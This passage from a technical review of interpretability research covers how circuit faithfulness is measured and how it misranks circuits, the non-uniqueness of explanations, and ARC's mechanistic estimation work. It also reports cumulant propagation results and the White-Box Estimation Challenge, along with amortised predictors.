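A circuit passes each of the first two tests if the test detects no problem. Shi and colleagues did not measure how often the tests miss a problem, so a pass is weaker evidence than a failure.

Despite these failures, the circuits are not arbitrary. The IOI and greater-than circuits were significantly more faithful than random circuits containing 90 per cent of the model. But they also included edges they didn't need. Shi and colleagues could remove about half of the greater-than circuit's edges and about a fifth of the IOI circuit's with little effect on faithfulness.

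Removing a circuit was an unreliable test by itself. With counterfactual activations, knocking out the IOI or greater-than circuit changed the output more than knocking out the entire model. This did not happen with zero ablation.

### When the worse circuit scores higher

Benchmarks use faithfulness to choose between circuits, so an error in the score matters most when it changes their ranking. Geng and colleagues studied how often this happens. They used four tasks in pretrained models with published circuits (IOI, greater-than, docstring and completing acronyms) and ten InterpBench networks. They compared only circuits of equal size, because a larger circuit might preserve more behaviour simply by leaving out less.

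Their standard of comparison is a held-out quality measure, Q. It is the share of answers on new prompts for which the circuit's top choice matches that of the intact network, including the network's mistakes. (For greater-than, any later year counts as correct.) While the circuit runs, the excluded edges carry activations from other prompts, and Q averages over three such "donor" prompts for each test prompt. The main faithfulness score, F, is the negative KL divergence between the circuit's predictions and the network's on a separate validation set. Faithfulness misranks a better circuit B and a worse circuit W if

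Q(B) > Q(W) but F(W) > F(B)

For example, B might match 95 per cent of the network's answers and W only 90 per cent, while W has the smaller KL divergence. Someone choosing by KL divergence would then pick W, even though its agreement with the network is five percentage points lower.

In the first experiment, which involved no discovery method, Geng and colleagues edited each reference circuit by swapping some of its components, from a single one up to 75 per cent, for others outside it. They then compared pairs of edited circuits. When they scored faithfulness with donor activations, it misranked 4 to 8 per cent of pairs in the pretrained models and 1 to 16 per cent in the InterpBench networks. When they used zeros instead, the misranking rate for the greater-than task rose to 53 per cent, and the higher-scoring circuit in the misranked pairs was worse by an average of 26 points.

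The second experiment ran four discovery methods with 30 random seeds on each of the 14 tasks, which produced 1,680 circuits. The table shows the percentage of circuit pairs that faithfulness misranked, where each pair is two distinct circuits from the same method and task. Each cell gives the result for the pretrained models, then for the InterpBench networks. Edge-SP is the edge version of subnetwork probing.

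| Method | Donor activations | Averages | Zeros |
|---|---|---|---|
| EAP | 15.9 / 7.2 | 23.1 / 10.8 | 44.1 / 29.5 |
| EAP-IG | 24.4 / 2.5 | 46.2 / 2.4 | 37.6 / 5.7 |
| ACDC | 20.6 / 8.4 | 25.2 / 25.6 | 39.9 / 51.9 |
| Edge-SP | 13.2 / 16.2 | 18.8 / 15.4 | 42.9 / 38.9 |

Tossing a coin would misrank half of the pairs that differ in quality. Faithfulness does much better than this with donor activations, but sometimes only slightly better with zeros. The losses with donor activations were small, averaging 0.9 to 2.0 points in the pretrained models. In a test set of 100 prompts, each prompt accounts for one point, so some of these reversals are probably due to chance. Other scores were no more reliable. With donor activations, the pooled reversal rate in the pretrained models was 18.0 per cent for KL divergence, 16.4 per cent for a logit-difference score and 17.6 per cent for a probability-difference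 score.

Part of the disagreement follows from the definitions. Suppose the network gives two answers probabilities of 51 and 49 per cent, and a circuit reverses them. The KL divergence is only 0.0008, but the top answer changes. If the network instead gives 90 and 10 per cent and the circuit gives 60 and 40, the divergence is 0.23, but the top answer stays the same. So F and Q can rank circuits differently even if both work as intended.

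Q also can't identify the mechanism, as Geng and colleagues acknowledge, because it measures only the circuit's answers and itself relies on ablation. The published docstring circuit agrees with its network on 34 per cent of answers, and Edge-SP's circuits average 37 per cent. The Edge-SP circuits may be better than the published one, or they may only match the network's answers better under this ablation.

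### Restoring the surroundings

Geng and colleagues attribute many misrankings to what they call context distortion. Components in a circuit still receive input from outside it, and ablation changes that input. A circuit can therefore score well because it still functions when given the replacement signals, as the backup component B does in the two-path example.

To test this, they selected 100 misrankings that also appeared on the held-out prompts and in which Q differed by at least half a point. They then restored the intact network's activations on some of the excluded connections, leaving both circuits unchanged. In 96 cases, they found a restoration that made the better circuit score higher on both validation and held-out prompts. In 60 cases, it was enough to restore about 5 per cent of the possible groups of connections, usually the excluded inputs to a single component.

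The search had up to 50 attempts per case to find a restoration that worked, and the restored activations can carry information that the circuit would not have computed. The experiment is good evidence that the surroundings can determine which circuit scores higher, but Geng and colleagues do not offer restoration as a replacement for faithfulness.

### Different circuits for the same computation

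In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) tested whether a network has two mechanisms when two searches return different circuits. They used a copying task in which the model sees a sequence such as "A B C D … A B C" and has to output "D". The rule was always the same, but they sorted the words into four bands by how often they occur in the model's training data. They ran ACDC on each band and on a mixed control, with three separate samples of data, in five Pythia models with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters, which produced 75 circuits.

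The circuits differed by frequency band. In the largest model, the average overlap (shared edges divided by all the edges in either circuit) was 0.385 for two circuits from the same band and 0.366 for two from different bands. This gap was statistically reliable in every model, but it was much smaller than the differences between circuits from repeated runs on the same band.

Bayat Makou and colleagues then asked whether the edges found for only one band did anything special for that band. They started with the edges common to all five conditions, added one band's own edges, and measured

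transfer efficiency = average gain in accuracy on the other conditions ÷ gain on the edges' own band

In the largest model, the additional edges raised accuracy by 0.756 on their own band and by 0.733 elsewhere, an efficiency (the second gain divided by the first) of 0.97. If rare words had a separate mechanism, the efficiency should have been well below 1. It was 0.81 in the smallest model and above 0.92 in the others. Exchanging internal activations between bands also worked at least 94 per cent of the time in all but the smallest model.

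The circuits were not completely interchangeable. In the largest model, circuits found on the two less frequent bands scored 92 per cent on the more frequent words, while circuits found on the more frequent bands scored 72 per cent on the less frequent words. Bayat Makou and colleagues attribute this difference to the larger size of the circuits for rarer words. On a second task, subject–verb agreement, the asymmetry reversed in four of the five models, which fits that explanation better than a special mechanism for rare words.

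One check of whether the tests could detect two mechanisms used small transformers trained on a task with two rules. Depending on a cue at the start, the model had to either copy from the prompt or use a memorized table. In six of the networks, direct ablation confirmed that the rules depended on different groups of components. Circuits for the two rules had an average overlap of 0.21, compared with 0.79 for repeated runs on the same rule, and edges specific to one rule gave no benefit on the other. The tests can therefore detect a clear split in a small network, but they might miss a subtler one in a language model. Because the tests treat an edge as the same at every token position, they could also miss mechanisms that use the same edge at different positions.

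The level of evaluation also affects these comparisons. Edge-level evaluation keeps only the selected edges, while source-level evaluation keeps every outgoing edge of any component that has at least one selected edge. For the core common to all five conditions, accuracy was 0.22 higher with source-level evaluation than with edge-level evaluation in the smallest model, and 0.85 higher in the largest. The source-level score includes the effect of connections that the circuit does not contain, and it is the same for two circuits that select different edges from the same components.

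Bayat Makou and colleagues distinguish three possible reasons for disagreement: the discovery method may be unstable, the network may contain several subgraphs that work equally well, or it may have several independent pathways. Their results support the first two. They say researchers would have to ablate several circuits in a targeted way to establish the third.

Overlap alone can't separate these possibilities. Li and Subramani found an overlap of only 0.23 between two methods' circuits for the same task, but 0.56 between one method's circuits for two different tasks, so the choice of method affected overlap more than the choice of task. Some disagreements are real. Rai and colleagues compared 136 pairs of variants of the same task and found that a circuit from one variant often failed on the other. In the clearest cases, neither circuit explained the model's behaviour on the other variant.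 Testing each circuit on the other's inputs can distinguish such cases from those in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*.

### How many explanations can one network have?

In a very small network, it is possible to count them. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons to compute the exclusive-or of two inputs, x and y. At least two algorithms do this:

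- (x or y) and not (x and y)
- (x and not y) or (y and not x)

They have different intermediate steps, so they are different explanations of the network.

Méloux and colleagues ran every possible circuit as a separate network and found 85 that always gave the right answer. On average, they found 536 ways to interpret each circuit's neurons as logic gates that were consistent with the activations. They also started with two algorithms, searched for neurons that matched the intermediate steps under interchange interventions, and found 159 perfect matches, including some for each algorithm. The criteria therefore do not single out one explanation, which in statistical terms means the explanation is not identifiable.

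As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000, and no network had exactly one interpretation. Choosing the smallest circuit did not single out one explanation either.

These counts may overstate the problem for language models. Exclusive-or has only four input combinations and a yes-or-no answer, so a circuit can easily be perfect. Training one network on several logic gates at once also reduced the number of explanations, at least up to four gates, and a language model learns far more tasks than that. However, the researchers also found 3,209 valid circuits in the last layers of a larger network that distinguishes handwritten zeros from ones.

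Some evidence also comes from language models. *All Circuits Lead to Rome* defines "strong" non-uniqueness as the existence of two circuits that both meet a set standard of faithfulness but share few edges. According to *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (2026), Chen and colleagues found sparse, faithful circuits with different structures for the same task in large language models. In one of the sparsest, no single edge was necessary.

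Whether this matters depends on what the explanation is for. Méloux and colleagues describe a pragmatic view that accepts several explanations if each lets people predict or control the network. They compare this with classical mechanics, which has two standard formulations that describe different underlying quantities but give the same predictions. The comparison works less well for circuits, because two circuits with the same output can lead to different predictions about an intervention. In the example with two paths, someone who wants to switch off the behaviour needs to know about both A and B.

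### Comparing mechanisms without describing them

Another response is to ask whether two networks use the same algorithm, without first stating what that algorithm is. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (Sun and Toneva, 2026) calls this interpretive equivalence. Two interpretations are equivalent if every network that implements one also implements the other.

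Nobody can list all those networks, so their algorithm, Congruity, samples some of them:

1. Make a variant of each network by altering components outside its circuit, which should leave the mechanism unchanged.
2. Check whether the first network's internal activations are closer to those of its own variant or to those of the second network. The measure of distance is how well a linear map can turn one set of activations into the other.
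3. Do the same for the second network.
4. Repeat n times, and let s be the number of comparisons in which a network is closer to its own variant.

The score is 1 − |s/n − 1|, where n is the number of repetitions and s is the number of comparisons in which a network is closer to its own variant than to the other network. With 100 repetitions there are 200 comparisons. If s is 190, the score is 0.1, which suggests different mechanisms. If s is 110, the score is 0.9, because the other network is almost as close as the variant.

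Sun and Toneva calibrated the method on six programs that check whether a list of ten numbers contains each number from 1 to 10. They built 100 networks for each program. Four of the programs sort the list, and two look for duplicates. Pairs of networks with the same program had high scores, pairs with different sorting programs averaged 0.43, and pairs with one program of each type averaged 0.01. An intermediate score may therefore indicate related algorithms.

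On IOI, the averages were 0.73 within the Pythia family, 0.92 within the GPT-2 family and 0.13 between the two. Earlier circuit studies had also found that the two families use different circuits. But this agreement is not fully independent evidence, because Congruity used those studies' circuits to decide which components to alter. If a circuit omits an important component, the variants may no longer share the network's mechanism. Congruity therefore supplements circuit evaluation and depends on already having a reasonably good circuit.

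### Why keep faithfulness, and what to add

Faithfulness is a causal test, so a component can't score well merely because its activity is correlated with the answer. It also doesn't require a known correct circuit, so it can be used on ordinary language models. High scores are hard to get by chance. All 75 circuits for the copying task did better than each of 100 random circuits of the same size. The published IOI circuit matched GPT-2 small's answer on 99 per cent of held-out prompts.

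These are good reasons to keep faithfulness as a first test. Further tests can address particular failures:

| Possible failure | Additional test | What the test leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| The score depends on the ablation | Repeat it with several ablations, and state which information the circuit should supply | Which ablation suits the question |
| A good average hides bad cases | Report the spread and the worst examples | Inputs that nobody tried |
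| The circuit benefits from altered surroundings | Compare answers on held-out prompts, and restore some of the original activations | Whether restored activations supply the answer themselves |
| The circuit contains unnecessary edges | Compare each edge with randomly added ones | Groups of edges that matter only together |
| The network has another route | Remove the circuit and test what remains | Backups that become active only after the removal |
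| Edges vary from run to run | Repeat the search on new samples, and keep the edges that most runs select | Whether the discarded edges form a working alternative |
| Different circuits look like different mechanisms | Test each circuit, edge by edge, on the other's inputs | Differences between token positions or within components |

None of these tests can show that a circuit is the only adequate explanation. That would require checking the alternatives, which Méloux and colleagues could do exhaustively only in tiny networks. Even the practical tests can require a lot of computation. Finding the 75 copying circuits took about 736 GPU-hours, and Bayat Makou and colleagues had enough compute for only three samples per condition, although they recommend at least five for models with a billion parameters or more.

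## Can understanding be scored by predicting a network's average output from its weights?

The Alignment Research Center (ARC), which works on the theory of AI alignment, scores explanations only by their usefulness, so it does not have to choose between equally faithful circuits. It tests whether knowing a network's internals gives a more accurate estimate of the network's average output than running the network on random inputs, with the same amount of computation.

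ARC is interested in predicting average outputs from weights because some failures are too rare to estimate practically by sampling. Its *Competing with sampling* (2025) gives the example of a detector that labels a model's output as catastrophic only when three conditions all hold, each true for one input in a million. If the model's structure shows that the conditions are independent, the chance of a catastrophe is 10⁻¹⁸. Estimating this only by running the model would take about 10¹⁸ runs, whereas estimating each condition's probability separately takes about 3 million in total.

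ARC doesn't expect people to be able to follow such explanations in general. An explanation could be written in a formal language and be just as long and unreadable as the network's list of weights, provided that an algorithm can use it to make good estimates. Most other interpretability researchers want a partial explanation that a person can understand.

### The matching sampling principle

Averaging a network's output over N random inputs estimates its mean output with an expected squared error equal to the output's variance divided by N. ARC conjectures that an estimator that uses the network's structure can always do at least as well in the same time, and calls this the matching sampling principle.

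Let M be an architecture and θ the parameters of a particular network. The network's input has two parts, a context c and a remainder x, both made of random bits, and its output M_θ(c, x) is a number. The principle says that every architecture has an estimator G, and every choice of θ has an explanation π, such that the following hold for every tolerance ε above 0:

- The length of π is at most a constant multiple of the length of θ.
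- G(θ, π, c, ε) takes at most a constant multiple of the time needed to run the network 1/ε² times.
- E_c[(G(θ, π, c, ε) − E_x[M_θ(c, x)])²] ≤ ε² × E_c[Var_x(M_θ(c, x))]
- G is mechanistic.

The third condition limits G's average squared error to that of averaging 1/ε² samples. If ε is 0.1, for example, G can take about as long as 100 runs of the network, and its average squared error can be at most a hundredth of the output's variance.

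The explanation π is extra information the estimator G receives about a particular network. If there were no context c, π could contain the network's average output and G could copy it. The context prevents this because G has to give a different average for each randomly chosen c, and a short π cannot list them all.

This version requires only that a good explanation exist. A second version, which ARC calls "train and explain", also requires an algorithm that can find it. The algorithm follows the network's training and builds up π along the way, taking at most a constant multiple of the training time. If it took exactly as long as training, producing an explained network would take twice as much computation as producing an unexplained one.

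ARC has no formal definition of "mechanistic". Roughly, a mechanistic estimator deduces its answer from the network's structure, while sampling assumes that the tested inputs are typical of the rest. Suppose a simple argument suggests that a network with n-bit inputs has an average output of 0, but the network outputs 1 on all of a hundred tested inputs. Sampling would put the average at 1. A mechanistic estimator would put it at 100/2ⁿ, because it would count the hundred observed outputs but have no structural reason to change the estimate of 0 for the other inputs. It could answer 1 only if π explained why the output is always 1. A mechanistic estimator may therefore run the network, as long as it doesn't extrapolate from the runs.

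Another of ARC's examples shows why the conjecture might be true. A circuit of logic gates has 100 input bits and outputs 1 on 49 per cent of inputs, although a simple argument predicts 50 per cent. Sampling needs about 10,000 runs to detect the difference. If only the first ten bits affect the output, π can include this fact, and G can find the exact average by checking all 1,024 combinations of those bits. If G has time to check only 512, it can count half of the rest as 1s, but this is only slightly more accurate than sampling. Cases like this are why ARC claims only to match sampling in general. It expects much larger gains on highly structured networks, which should include trained ones.

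Nobody has proved the principle, so ARC works on special cases. In the main one so far, the networks have random weights. ARC treats the weights as the context c and leaves θ and π empty, so the estimator receives each network's weights but no explanation.

### From one neuron to two layers

For a single neuron, the weights give the answer exactly. Let the input x be a list of independent standard normal numbers, and let the neuron output ReLU(w·x), where w is its weight vector and ReLU(z) is z if z is positive and 0 otherwise. The sum w·x has a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation |w|, the length of the weight vector. Integrating over its positive half gives

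E[ReLU(w·x)] = |w| / √(2π)

If |w| = 1, the mean is 0.399. The error from estimating it by sampling depends on the output's variance. The mean of the squared output is 1/2, so the variance is 1/2 − 1/(2π), or 0.341. Averaging 1,000 samples therefore has an expected squared error of about 0.00034, or a typical error of about 0.018. The formula gives the exact mean and takes about as much compute as running the neuron once.

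A second layer makes the problem harder, because its inputs are no longer normal or independent. Suppose a second-layer neuron receives ReLU(a) − ReLU(b) and applies another ReLU, where a and b are both standard normal. Its average output depends on how a and b are related:

| Relation between a and b | True average output | Estimate that treats the neuron's input as normal |
|---|---|---|
| Identical | 0 | 0 |
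| Independent | 0.282 | 0.329 |
| Opposite (b = −a) | 0.399 | 0.399 |

Each first-layer neuron has the same distribution in all three rows, so an estimator that tracked neurons one at a time, without their covariance, would give the same answer for all three. The estimates in the last column use the correct mean and variance of the second neuron's input, but the estimate for the independent case is still 17 per cent too high. In that case the input is not normal, because it is exactly 0 a quarter of the time.

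This error is smaller in wide networks, because a sum of many weakly related terms is much closer to a normal distribution than a difference of two terms is. Errors grow with depth, however, because each layer's estimates depend on those of the layers before it.

### How cumulant propagation works

Cumulants are statistics that describe a distribution in increasing detail. The first-order cumulants are the means, and the second-order ones are the variances and covariances. The third-order ones measure how lopsided a neuron's distribution is and how the joint distribution of two or three neurons departs from a normal one. All cumulants above the second order are zero for a normal distribution.

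Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*, pass cumulants forward through a stand-alone MLP. They choose a maximum order K and proceed as follows:

1. Start with the cumulants of the input, which are 1 for each variance and 0 for everything else.
2. Multiply by the layer's weights. This step is exact. For example, the new covariance of neurons i and j is the sum of W_ia × W_jb × Cov(a, b) over all pairs of inputs a and b.
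3. Apply the ReLU. Approximate it by a sum of polynomials (a Hermite expansion), work out the new cumulants from the old ones, and drop the smaller terms.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 for each layer, and report the means at the end.

No input passes through the network at any point.

Step 3 requires care about which terms to drop. If two standard normal numbers have correlation ρ, the covariance of their ReLUs begins

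Cov = ρ/4 + ρ²/(4π) + …

In a random network of width 256, the correlation ρ between two different neurons is typically around 1/√256, or 1/16. Keeping only the first term then loses about 2 per cent of the covariance. But a neuron's variance is its covariance with itself, so ρ = 1 and the first term alone gives 0.25 instead of 0.341. This 27 per cent loss doesn't shrink as the network gets wider.

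Wu and colleagues therefore use a separate calculation for cumulants that involve the same neuron more than once, expanding powers of the ReLU as well as the ReLU itself. When K is odd, they also track one number that summarizes the next order. Without these two adjustments, the estimator's error stopped shrinking as the networks grew wider.

Earlier researchers propagated means and covariances through networks, which corresponds to K = 2. A large body of theory on wide random networks mostly describes averages over all possible weights. Wu and colleagues instead estimate the output of one particular network, so two networks drawn from the same distribution get different estimates.

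### Results for random networks

Running a network of width n takes time proportional to n², so sampling reaches a squared error of ε² in time proportional to n²/ε². Wu and colleagues prove that their best algorithm needs time proportional to n/ε², which makes it n times faster, apart from constants. The basic version of cumulant propagation takes about as long as sampling. The speedup comes from storing the cumulants in factorized form, which can represent the n³ entries of a full third-order table with about n² numbers.

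The theorem applies when the permitted squared error is at most about 1/n². It also assumes polynomial activation functions instead of the ReLU, although Wu and colleagues expect they could extend the proof. Most importantly, it treats the number of layers, L, as fixed. They conjecture that the error, relative to the variance of the output, is at most proportional to (L/n)ᴷ, so deep, narrow networks should be the hardest case.

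Their experiments used ReLU networks and took estimates from about 17 billion samples per network as the reference. At width 256 and equal FLOPs (floating-point operations), for networks with two hidden layers, the best versions were about 1,000 times as accurate as sampling. For networks with four, they were 10 to 100 times as accurate. With eight hidden layers, they began to do worse than sampling when K reached 4. Quasi-Monte Carlo, which spreads its sample points more evenly, improved on ordinary sampling by a factor of 1 to 10.

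ARC's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* acknowledges that the algorithms are often slower than sampling in actual running time because nobody has seriously optimized them for hardware.

The test closest to ARC's original motivation involved rare events. Wu and colleagues replaced the final ReLU with a function that outputs 1 if its input is above 3 and 0 otherwise, so that the average output is a small probability. They compared cumulant propagation with an estimate from 5,695 samples, which takes about the same amount of compute. Sampling is worse than guessing zero once the probability falls below 1 in 5,695. Cumulant propagation had a relative error of under 30 per cent at probabilities a hundred times lower than that threshold, and it beat every alternative until the probabilities were nearly 10,000 times lower than the threshold.

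Wu and colleagues also used the estimates to train a network of width 8 to imitate a random network of width 16, using gradient descent on the estimated loss without sampling any inputs. This worked, but was slightly less efficient than ordinary training. They suggest that the estimates may get worse as the weights stop being random.

### The White-Box Estimation Challenge

In May 2026, ARC and the competition platform AIcrowd opened the White-Box Estimation Challenge (WhestBench), a public contest on the same problem. Contestants submit a program that takes the weights of a random ReLU network and estimates every neuron's average output. Only the last layer counts towards the score. The organisers explained in AIcrowd's *Townhall Summary & Recording* (2026) that this keeps the task to one well-defined problem instead of one for each depth.

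The reference values come from running each network on a billion random inputs. They have a small error of their own, which AIcrowd puts at about 2 × 10⁻¹⁰ in mean squared error. The score for each network is

score = mean squared error × max(0.1, C/B)

where C is the computation the program used and B is the budget. The final score is the average over all networks, and lower is better. If a program exceeds the budget on a network, the grader replaces its estimates with zeros and sets the compute factor to 1.

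The minimum factor appears to have been 0.1 in every round, although an early version of AIcrowd's challenge page gives 0.5, along with a budget half the size of the actual warm-up budget. AIcrowd's starter guide lists 0.1 with the correct warm-up budget. In Phase 1, the entry described in *Phase 1 write-up* received a factor of 0.169, which rules out a minimum of 0.5. For Phase 2, contestant 504aldo also gives 0.1 in *Everything we tried*.

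The size of the networks changed twice, as AIcrowd's *Phase 1 of the White-Box Estimation Challenge is LIVE* (2026) and AIcrowd's *Phase 2 of the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge is live* (2026) set out:

| Round | Width | Layers | Layers ÷ width | Budget per network (FLOPs) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Warm-up | 256 | 8 | 1/32 | 6.8 × 10¹⁰ |
| Phase 1 | 256 | 32 | 1/8 | 2.72 × 10¹¹ |
| Phase 2 | 1,024 | 16 | 1/64 | 2.2 × 10¹² |

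One run of a network costs about 2 × width² × layers FLOPs, so each budget pays for about 65,000 runs.

Plain sampling gets the same score whether it uses all of the budget or a tenth of it, because halving the number of samples doubles the expected error but also halves the compute factor. That score is a natural baseline. An entry that gets a tenth of the baseline score is ten times as efficient as plain sampling, provided it uses at least a tenth of the budget. The factor doesn't fall any further below that point, so ARC's own covariance propagation, which used only 2.35 per cent of the budget in Phase 2, was scored as if it had used 10 per cent.

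### Why sampling led Phase 1

ARC allowed any method, including sampling, but strongly expected the best methods not to use it. In Phase 1, the leading methods were mostly variations of sampling.

Plain sampling scored about 6.5 × 10⁻⁷ on the public test networks. Several teams improved on this by using the fact that doubling the input to a ReLU network without bias terms doubles its output. The effect of the input's length can therefore be calculated exactly, and only its direction needs sampling. *Kerdock/MUB Spherical Cubature for White-Box Activation Estimation* (skye_nygaard, 2026) replaced random directions with a fixed, very evenly spread set of 66,048. This gave a mean squared error of 2.4 × 10⁻⁷ and a score of 1.55 × 10⁻⁷, about four times better than plain sampling's score.

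Other entries saved computation by identifying neurons that are almost always off, whose output they could skip, and neurons that are almost always on, for which the ReLU has no effect. *A technique census of Phase 1*, a contestant's survey of the published methods, describes entries that combined these shortcuts with sampling.

According to the same survey, estimators that propagated only means and covariances reached an error of about 9 × 10⁻⁷ at best, which is worse than plain sampling. Adding third-order cumulants reduced the error by a factor of 46 with 4 layers, but by only 1.3 with 32 layers. The fourth-order version ran out of memory, even with 122 gigabytes.

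These methods become less accurate in deeper networks because each layer adds error to the estimated means. At the scale of weights used in the contest, that error neither grows nor shrinks as it passes through later layers, so it accumulates. Sampling doesn't have this problem, since every run computes the network's output exactly. The sampling error depends only on how much the final output varies and on the number of runs.

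One contestant gave an estimator the true means and covariances at every layer to separate the inherited errors from the rest. The estimator scored 5.5 × 10⁻⁸, which would have placed about fifth, according to an August update to *A Technique Census of Phase 1* (jamesrahenry, 2026). Means and covariances therefore describe each layer fairly well, but they are difficult to calculate accurately after many layers.

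The update also compares a simple analytic method with plain sampling over a range of network sizes. At width 64, the analytic method lost its advantage before 24 layers, but at width 1,024 it stayed ahead until at least 48. At the size used in Phase 1, the two were about equal. However, sampling was given only twice as many runs as the network's width, or 512 for a Phase 1 network, compared with about 65,000 in the contest. More runs keep improving a sampling estimate, but extra computation cannot remove the error of an analytic method of fixed order.

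Some of the best documented entries combined the two approaches. A team called Puffi used evenly spread directions and corrected the result with an analytic estimate of the ninth layer, which relied on coefficients fitted beforehand. The correction reduced the error by 17.6 per cent, and the entry scored 9.1 × 10⁻⁸. The leader of the final public ranking, ednacob, scored 1.8 × 10⁻⁸, about 35 times better than plain sampling. As of the August update, ednacob had not published a method, so the most efficient approach to Phase 1 remains unknown.

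### Wider and shallower networks

AIcrowd announced that Phase 2 would use wider and shallower networks to make methods like cumulant propagation more competitive. This change reduced L/n from 1/8 to 1/64. For K = 3, the conjectured error bound is proportional to (L/n)³, so it became 512 times smaller.

The public scores changed accordingly. The two cumulant entries in the table below are by different teams, Puffi in Phase 1 and 504aldo in Phase 2, but both track third-order cumulants and approximate fourth-order ones.

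| Method | Phase 1 score | Phase 2 score |
|---|---|---|
| Plain sampling | 6.5 × 10⁻⁷ | 1.2 × 10⁻⁶ |
| Means and covariances | about 9 × 10⁻⁷ | 3.9 × 10⁻⁷ |
| Third-order cumulants, approximate fourth | 1.7 × 10⁻⁶ | 5.4 × 10⁻⁹ |

This kind of cumulant method was more than twice as bad as plain sampling in Phase 1, but about 200 times better in Phase 2.

504aldo calculated that the published third-order algorithm would need 3.7 times the permitted computation at this size, so fitting the method within the limit took considerable work. Part of the fourth-order information is nearly proportional to the covariances, so a single fitted number per layer could replace a large calculation. This halved the error. The third-order contributions of early layers lie mostly in a few directions after passing through several more layers, so compressing them saved further computation. The final version used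 about a quarter of the permitted computation, 95 per cent of it on third-order cumulants.

This entry ranked around tenth on the public leaderboard on 10 September. The leader's score was about 2.7 × 10⁻⁹, half of 504aldo's, and 504aldo did not know what method the top entries used. The public results therefore show that cumulant methods became far better than plain sampling, but not that the winning method was mechanistic.

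Submissions closed on 17 October. AIcrowd planned to decide the prizes by running each team's chosen entry on new networks, and a contestant on its forum said the winners would be announced on 15 November. The organisers do not appear to have published a final ranking by early December 2026, so all the scores above are provisional.

Changing the networks was reasonable for a contest meant to improve cumulant propagation, but it means we can't tell from either phase whether mechanistic estimation beats sampling in general. The answer depends on the ratio of depth to width, and ARC hopes to reduce this dependence. Activations in deeper layers vary mostly along a few directions, and ARC said at the town hall that it was exploring ways to devote more computation to them. It also acknowledged that adding higher orders eventually makes the estimates worse. ARC expected this to matter mainly for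 very narrow networks, but the results with 32 layers suggest that higher orders can also stop helping at width 256.

### A clear target without a learned mechanism

Estimating an average avoids several problems of circuit evaluation. Researchers don't have to choose an ablation or rely on a reference circuit that might be wrong. Anyone with enough computing power can check the answer, and no judge has to decide whether an explanation is convincing. The design also allows explanations too complex for people to understand, which may be the only complete ones for a large model.

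But a good score is weak evidence of understanding. The evenly spread directions that beat plain sampling by a factor of four are the same for every network. Choosing them requires knowledge of ReLU networks in general, but not of what makes a particular network's output high or low. The matching sampling principle excludes such methods by requiring the estimator to be mechanistic. The contest's score can't enforce this, because nobody has defined "mechanistic" precisely enough for a grader to check. ARC accepts this because it thinks people should ultimately use whatever works best, though it also offers a discretionary prize that favours mechanistic ideas, according to its *Algorithmic contribution prize guidelines*.

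Mixing the two kinds of method can also improve a score. *Complementary Errors Beat Either Branch* (2026) describes a Phase 2 entry that gave 75 per cent of the weight to covariance propagation and 25 per cent to sampling, and scored about 25 per cent lower than the baseline. This is a sensible way to estimate the average output, but the sampling part explains nothing about how the network produces it.

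A more basic limitation is that random networks have not learned anything. They contain no counterpart to the name movers in GPT-2 small. Cumulant propagation works on them because their activations are close to normal. ARC calls random networks the "base case" of its programme, by analogy with a proof by induction. The inductive step would be to update the estimator after each step of training. In a trained network, a few high-order cumulants may matter more than all the low-order ones, and the estimator would need advice about which ones to track. The explanation π provides this advice in the matching sampling principle, but the contest leaves it out, so it does not test whether anyone can write a useful explanation of a network.

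ARC has made some progress on trained networks with one very wide hidden layer, in which only the output weights are trained. It believes that an explanation of acceptable length can contain the information needed to estimate such a network's average output, but in 2025 it was still looking for an efficient way to use that information. ARC has also released AlgZoo, a collection of very small trained networks, for work on the harder problem.

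Even a trained network's average output can be easy to predict without understanding the network. Suppose one network computes the exclusive-or of 100 random bits, and another's output is a fixed but arbitrary pattern with equally many 0s and 1s. Both average exactly 0.5, and a simple argument that ignores all structure would also give 0.5. Adding a context c doesn't always help, because if c fixes 50 of the bits, the exclusive-or still averages 0.5 over the rest. The estimate is correct, but it doesn't show that the first network follows a rule.

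The inputs are also simpler than a language model's. They follow a standard normal distribution, which has a known formula that cumulant propagation uses from the first step. Wu and colleagues list handling inputs available only as examples, such as ordinary text, as an open problem.

Finally, the benchmark scores estimates against values obtained by sampling. A billion runs are enough to check an average output, and 17 billion were enough for the rare events that Wu and colleagues studied. Neither number would be enough to check the estimated probability of a catastrophe that occurs once in 10¹⁸ runs, which is where a mechanistic estimate would be most valuable. We could trust an estimate that small only if it came with a proof, or if the method had been accurate on events common enough to check.

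## Should predictors trained beforehand on many networks be allowed?

WhestBench, ARC's estimation contest, limits how much computation a program may spend on each test network, but not how much its author spends before submitting it. A contestant can therefore work offline:

1. Collect many solved cases, such as networks paired with their average outputs.
2. Train a model to predict the answer from the network, then freeze it.
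3. Apply the frozen model to each new network, which usually takes far less computation than training did.

Researchers call this amortisation, because all the later cases share the cost of training.

### Sharing the cost of training

Let T be the cost of training, c the cost of applying the predictor to one case, and N the number of test cases. Then

cost per case = T/N + c

If a benchmark treats training as free, the cost per case is only c. A method that starts afresh has no training cost but usually costs more per case. Call that cost s. The trained predictor is cheaper overall when

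N > T / (s − c)

as long as c is less than s.

*MechRL* trained one predictor to find circuits in GPT-2 small. Training took about 600,000 runs of GPT-2, and finding the circuit for each new behaviour takes about 2,500 more. ACDC needed about 6,600 runs per behaviour, on average, for the seven behaviours held out from training. The predictor would therefore have to find circuits for about 146 behaviours before it used less computation in total than ACDC.

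| Number of behaviours | Predictor, training counted | Predictor, training free | ACDC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 88,200 | 2,500 | 6,600 |
| 146 | 6,600 | 2,500 | 6,600 |
| 1,000 | 3,100 | 2,500 | 6,600 |

A benchmark with seven behaviours would rank the predictor as the method that needs less computation if it ignored training, and as needing 13 times more if it counted training. *MechRL* claims no saving in total computation.

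### Turning weights back into programs

Tracr compiles short programs into transformer weights, so it can produce as many networks with known programs as a researcher wants. Thurnherr and Riesen (2024), in *Neural Decompiling of Tracr Transformers*, used it to train a model that does the reverse. They generated about 533,000 random programs of 5 to 12 lines and compiled each one. Their decompiler's architecture resembles that of Whisper, OpenAI's speech-to-text model, but it takes weight matrices instead of audio and outputs code instead of words.

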